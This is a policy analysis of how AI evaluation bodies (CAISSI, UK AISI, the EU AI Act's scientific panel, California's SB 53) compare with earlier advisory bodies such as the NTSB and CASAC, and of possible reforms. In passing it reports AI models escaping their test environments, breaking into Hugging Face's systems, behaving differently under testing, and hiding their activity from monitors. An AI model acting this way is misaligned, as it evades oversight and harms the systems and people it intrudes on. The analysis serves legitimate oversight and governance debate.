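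The centre's independence is also in doubt. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there to report to the heads of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

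Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. An adviser close to the decision-maker has more chances to be heard, and the GPT-5.6 case showed that the White House was making the important decisions. But the centre's officials would also find it harder to publish a result that contradicted the president's position, and outsiders would have less reason to believe a favourable one.

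UK AISI has more money than CAISI, but most of the models it tests are American. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

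If the companies complied and the American review took up the time before launch, UK AISI could not have reported weaknesses in these models in time for the developers to fix them before release. The request did not end UK AISI's access. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. Still, the episode showed that a foreign government can interrupt the institute's work with a request to two companies, and a larger budget would not prevent that.

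CAISSI still produces general guidance, and on 24 November it published a draft on evaluating "uplift", which is how much better someone can do a task, such as a cyberattack, with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. The draft is not binding, but legislators or regulators could later cite the final version, as Texas cited NIST's AI risk guidance. The final version could also help outside evaluators measure uplift in the same way, making their results easier to compare even if CAISSI no longer publishes its own.

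## Which features of earlier bodies AI evaluators have and lack

CAISSI and UK AISI publish some of their findings, but they lack the other features that gave earlier advisers influence over decisions. They have no legal right to information, nobody is required to respond to them, and the law does not protect their leaders or budgets. The EU's scientific panel on AI, which the European Commission appointed in June 2026, is stronger because a regulator must act on its formal warnings or close them within two weeks. The panel does not appear to have issued one yet.

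### Nine bodies compared

In the table, "through" an agency means the advisers depend on that agency for evidence. "Promise" means officials have said they will explain departures from the advice, but the law does not require them to.

| Body | Guaranteed access to information | Publication of findings | Duty to respond | Duty to give reasons | Automatic legal effect | Protected appointments and budget |
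|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | Through the FDA | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UK drugs council | No | Yes | No | Promise | No | No |
| NTSB | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| OTA (closed in 1995) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Appointments only |
| CASAC | Through EPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ACIP | Through the CDC | Yes | No | Promise | Yes | No |
| CAISSI | By agreement | Some | No | No | No | No |
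| UK AISI | By agreement | Some | No | No | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | Through the Commission | Mostly | Yes | For some refusals | No | Terms only |

The NTSB has "partly" under reasons because the transport secretary must explain a refusal but, unlike EPA, does not have to defend the explanation in court.

No researcher has tested any of these features in an experiment on a regulator, so even the strongest evidence for them comes from laws, court rulings and case histories.

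Support for guaranteed access is mainly theoretical. In the economic models, advisers matter most when they know something the decision-maker does not. An AI developer already knows its own model well, so evaluators can tell it something new mainly by being better at attacking the model. A government knows much less, so access probably matters more when evaluators advise governments.

There is weak evidence that publishing recommendations helps. Legislators had a remedy available after the Chatsworth and Washington crashes because the NTSB had publicly requested one, but they acted only after the disasters. There is also weak evidence that a duty to respond helps. It made the FAA put its refusal on cockpit traffic displays in writing, which later embarrassed the agency, but many other replies promise only to review the matter.

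The evidence that a duty to give reasons matters is strong, though nearly all of it comes from EPA, which is not allowed to cite costs when it sets air quality limits. The evidence for automatic legal effect is also strong, since insurers had to cover vaccines that ACIP recommended once the CDC adopted the recommendation. But that effect lasts only while people trust the advisers, as shown when states rewrote their laws to avoid the new committee.

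The case for protecting appointments and budgets is plausible but weak. Officials dismissed all the members of CASAC and ACIP, and Congress stopped funding OTA. But none of the nine bodies combines a strong legal tie with well-protected members, so it is unclear how much protection would have helped.

### Who sits on the EU panel

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and the Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the office. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members. It must include between one and three people from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries.

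The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most work in academia. Eleven come from outside the countries with guaranteed places, including two each from the United States, Britain and Canada and one from China, according to the European Commission's list. The members include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, one of the best-known AI researchers. They nominated the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

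During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees can serve, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Members have renewable two-year terms, and the regulation lets the Commission dismiss those who resign or break the rules on independence or confidentiality. It mentions no power to dismiss the whole panel, as American officials did with CASAC and ACIP. But the Commission decides whose terms to renew, and it could propose changes to the regulation.

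### How a qualified alert works

The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

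At least 31 of the 60 members must approve an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do, starting when it has a complete alert, so the deadline moves if the office asks for more information. It can choose from several measures:

- ask the developer for documents and information
- evaluate the model, possibly with help from members of the panel
- request that the developer take particular measures to reduce the risk

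The Commission can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act also allows fines and removal from the EU market. An alert does not trigger any of these measures automatically, and the office closes the alert if it decides not to act.

The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert, even though the office must give reasons when it refuses a much smaller request, such as the panel's request for information about a developer. The panel's opinions and recommendations must be published, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests", but this requirement does not mention alerts. The office could therefore dismiss a serious warning without the public learning of the warning or the reasons. By contrast, EPA had to defend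 its rejection of CASAC's advice on fine particles before three judges, who could read the committee's letters.

Two other rules could make alerts rare. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to obtain confidential information from a developer, and only that member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may see the documents. The other members would have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests.

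### What the panel has done so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor AI models until its own full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only two months before that date, so for most of the year nobody could issue an alert.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. The panel may have issued one that was not published, since the rules do not require the AI Office to announce alerts, but the Commission's accounts of the panel's work describe only advice. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. Since then, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests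 for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

The panel may have made these requests more thorough, but it did not cause the AI Office to start investigating. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office had sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the office documents voluntarily, which it judged insufficient. That judgement is some of the best evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, although a regulator with new powers may be inclined to find them.

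Even the AI Office's access to information is uncertain. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts some research and testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption puts testing outside the office's powers, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as unsettled. If the lawyers are right, the office's powers are weakest for the kind of incident that worried the panel.

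The duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness. The Act does not say clearly how serious an incident must be to require a report. In July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office. Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report a second incident, known as RubyGems, though it was in contact with the office.

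### California's Senate Bill 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. When a developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.

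The law does not require companies to use outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A company that hired no evaluators could comply by honestly describing its approach, though this might embarrass it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which gives the state some information that CAISI can get only by agreement.

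*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. California still has to work out much of the verification, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It will also need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so three states could soon depend on a small number of qualified assessors.

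SB 53 is closer to a publication rule than to a system of outside assessment. It is most likely to change a company's behaviour by letting people compare developers. If one developer reports that outsiders spent three months testing its model and a competitor reports no outside testing, customers and journalists can ask why. Nobody has yet shown that the reports changed a release.

### Limits of the comparison

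The earlier bodies mostly advised authorities that had a decision to make, while CAISSI and UK AISI mostly advise developers. A measure like the FDA's rate of agreement with its advisory committees would therefore mean little for the AI evaluators. No agency has to give reasons for ignoring the evaluators' advice.

The NTSB's recommendations to companies are a closer comparison. Recipients outside the federal transport agencies usually accept them, and OpenAI and Anthropic similarly fixed the flaws that evaluators found. But neither record shows how a developer would respond to a costly recommendation. The EU panel is more like CASAC because it advises a regulator with real powers.

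Speed is another difference. Taylor (2026), who helped establish the American centre in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that developers release systems about every six months. Closing an NTSB recommendation or tightening an EPA limit usually takes years. Even the EU panel's process can take much longer than its two-week deadline suggests. If the panel needs confidential documents, the AI Office has two weeks to process the request, the developer needs time to answer, and 31 members have to agree on an alert before the second two-week period begins. The process could easily take two months, a third of the usual time between releases.

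Slow advice can still be useful if it concerns something that lasts longer than one model, such as a method of testing or a way of isolating a model during tests. But evaluators who want to change a particular release need to reach the developer before launch. Taylor, who helped to create the centre, says it should have placed teams inside and alongside the companies, but had neither the money nor the access. He compares this kind of placement with chip manufacturing, in which engineers measure a wafer at each step instead of finding out at the end that it has failed.

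Test results may also be a poor guide to what happens after release. Suppose evaluators make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, about 1,000 of every 100,000 similar attempts after release would succeed. Drug trials can also miss rare side effects, but drug companies sell the same pill they tested, whereas an AI developer can change a model's tools, instructions and safeguards after the evaluation.

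Some models may also behave differently during testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from 40 experts convened by the UN, examined the Hugging Face break-in and warned that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are becoming "harder to monitor and better at finding loopholes or hiding their activity". If so, good test results will become less reassuring as models improve. Bad results will still be informative, because a model that misbehaves in front of evaluators has shown that it can do so.

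Finally, evaluators cannot publish everything. An FDA committee can discuss a drug's side effects in public without helping anyone cause them, but a description of a working attack on a model's safeguards would help attackers. If advice works by affecting reputations, outsiders have to be able to see it, so a company risks less by ignoring findings that evaluators keep secret.

### Statutory powers or voluntary cooperation

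The most ambitious reform would give evaluators binding powers. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested letting CAISSI decide when developers should pause. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers of advanced models from releasing them unless they took part. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

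Three non-profits and researchers including Stuart Russell have called on the EU, in an open letter to European leaders, to use the powers it already has (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argue that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU must be able to check claims such as how much computing power a company used or how its model scored. This is the best argument for statutory powers, since an evaluator that sees only what a developer offers cannot know what is missing.

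However, using legal powers requires skilled people. In June the AI Office had 140 staff, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office must cover every major developer in the world, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resources of its enforcement. Strong powers would also give an administration more reason to replace the evaluators, as American officials did with the members of CASAC and ACIP.

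The Trump administration prefers to keep testing voluntary. The best argument for this is that companies may show a helpful engineer weaknesses they would hide from a regulator, and the best evidence for it is the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025.

But developers then control what the evaluators see, and when. UK AISI's recent trouble with access shows that another government can also interfere. OpenAI kept in contact with the AI Office over the RubyGems incident after the office gained its enforcement powers, which is some early evidence that legal powers don't end cooperation. But a company facing possible fines has good reason to stay in contact, and it may still share less than it would with a body that could not punish it.

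### Publication and a duty to respond

Evaluators could have more influence without a veto if they published more and developers had to respond. Taylor wants CAISSI to publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the government's classified tests, starting with biological defence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Federal agencies would ask suppliers for evidence from those tests, including which limits they checked, how they checked them, and how uncertain the results were. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995, which Taylor credits with building the market for trustworthy ones.

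Government purchasing would give the tests some force without a new regulator. Only companies that want federal contracts would have to take part. This would probably affect large developers most, because the government buys so much software.

Critics of publication worry that attackers could learn from it what to avoid. Taylor replies that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them because they are open. The comparison is only partly convincing. A good encryption method relies on a secret key, so it stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. But a test of whether a model helps people make weapons loses value if a developer can train the model on the questions, and a list of successful attacks is dangerous until someone fixes the weaknesses they exploit.

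A register like the NTSB's could avoid much of this problem. It would give each finding a number, a broad category, a date and a status such as "fixed", "under discussion" or "refused", and leave out the details until they were safe to publish. The public would learn, for example, that a company had released a model with four serious findings still open. Developers would have to reply to each finding by a deadline, but could refuse to act on it.

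Companies could meet a duty to reply without doing anything else, as many of the FAA's answers to the NTSB show. The 90 days allowed for replies to the NTSB would also be too long for a model that its developer will replace in six months. A deadline of a week or two before release would be more useful, with a longer one for problems that affect several models. While testing remains voluntary, evaluators who publicly described a company's refusals could lose access, so a register of refusals would work better alongside a legal right to test.

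### Private assessors

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI. Taylor describes the idea as an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The leading companies would pay for the body, and it would test the models they volunteered up to 30 days before release.

The proposal addresses funding better than any of the others. The companies CAISSI tests can pay far higher salaries than it can, and a body they funded could hire people who understand the newest models. Private assessors would also be less exposed to elections and policy changes. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The companies would decide which models to submit and could threaten to stop paying.

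METR's review of Anthropic shows that a private assessor can publish an unwelcome verdict. Whether others would do the same depends partly on who qualifies as an assessor. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. Common requirements would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient assessor.

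The Federation of American Scientists would use government-funded research centres as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers for money. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they would not be independent of an administration that wanted a particular result.
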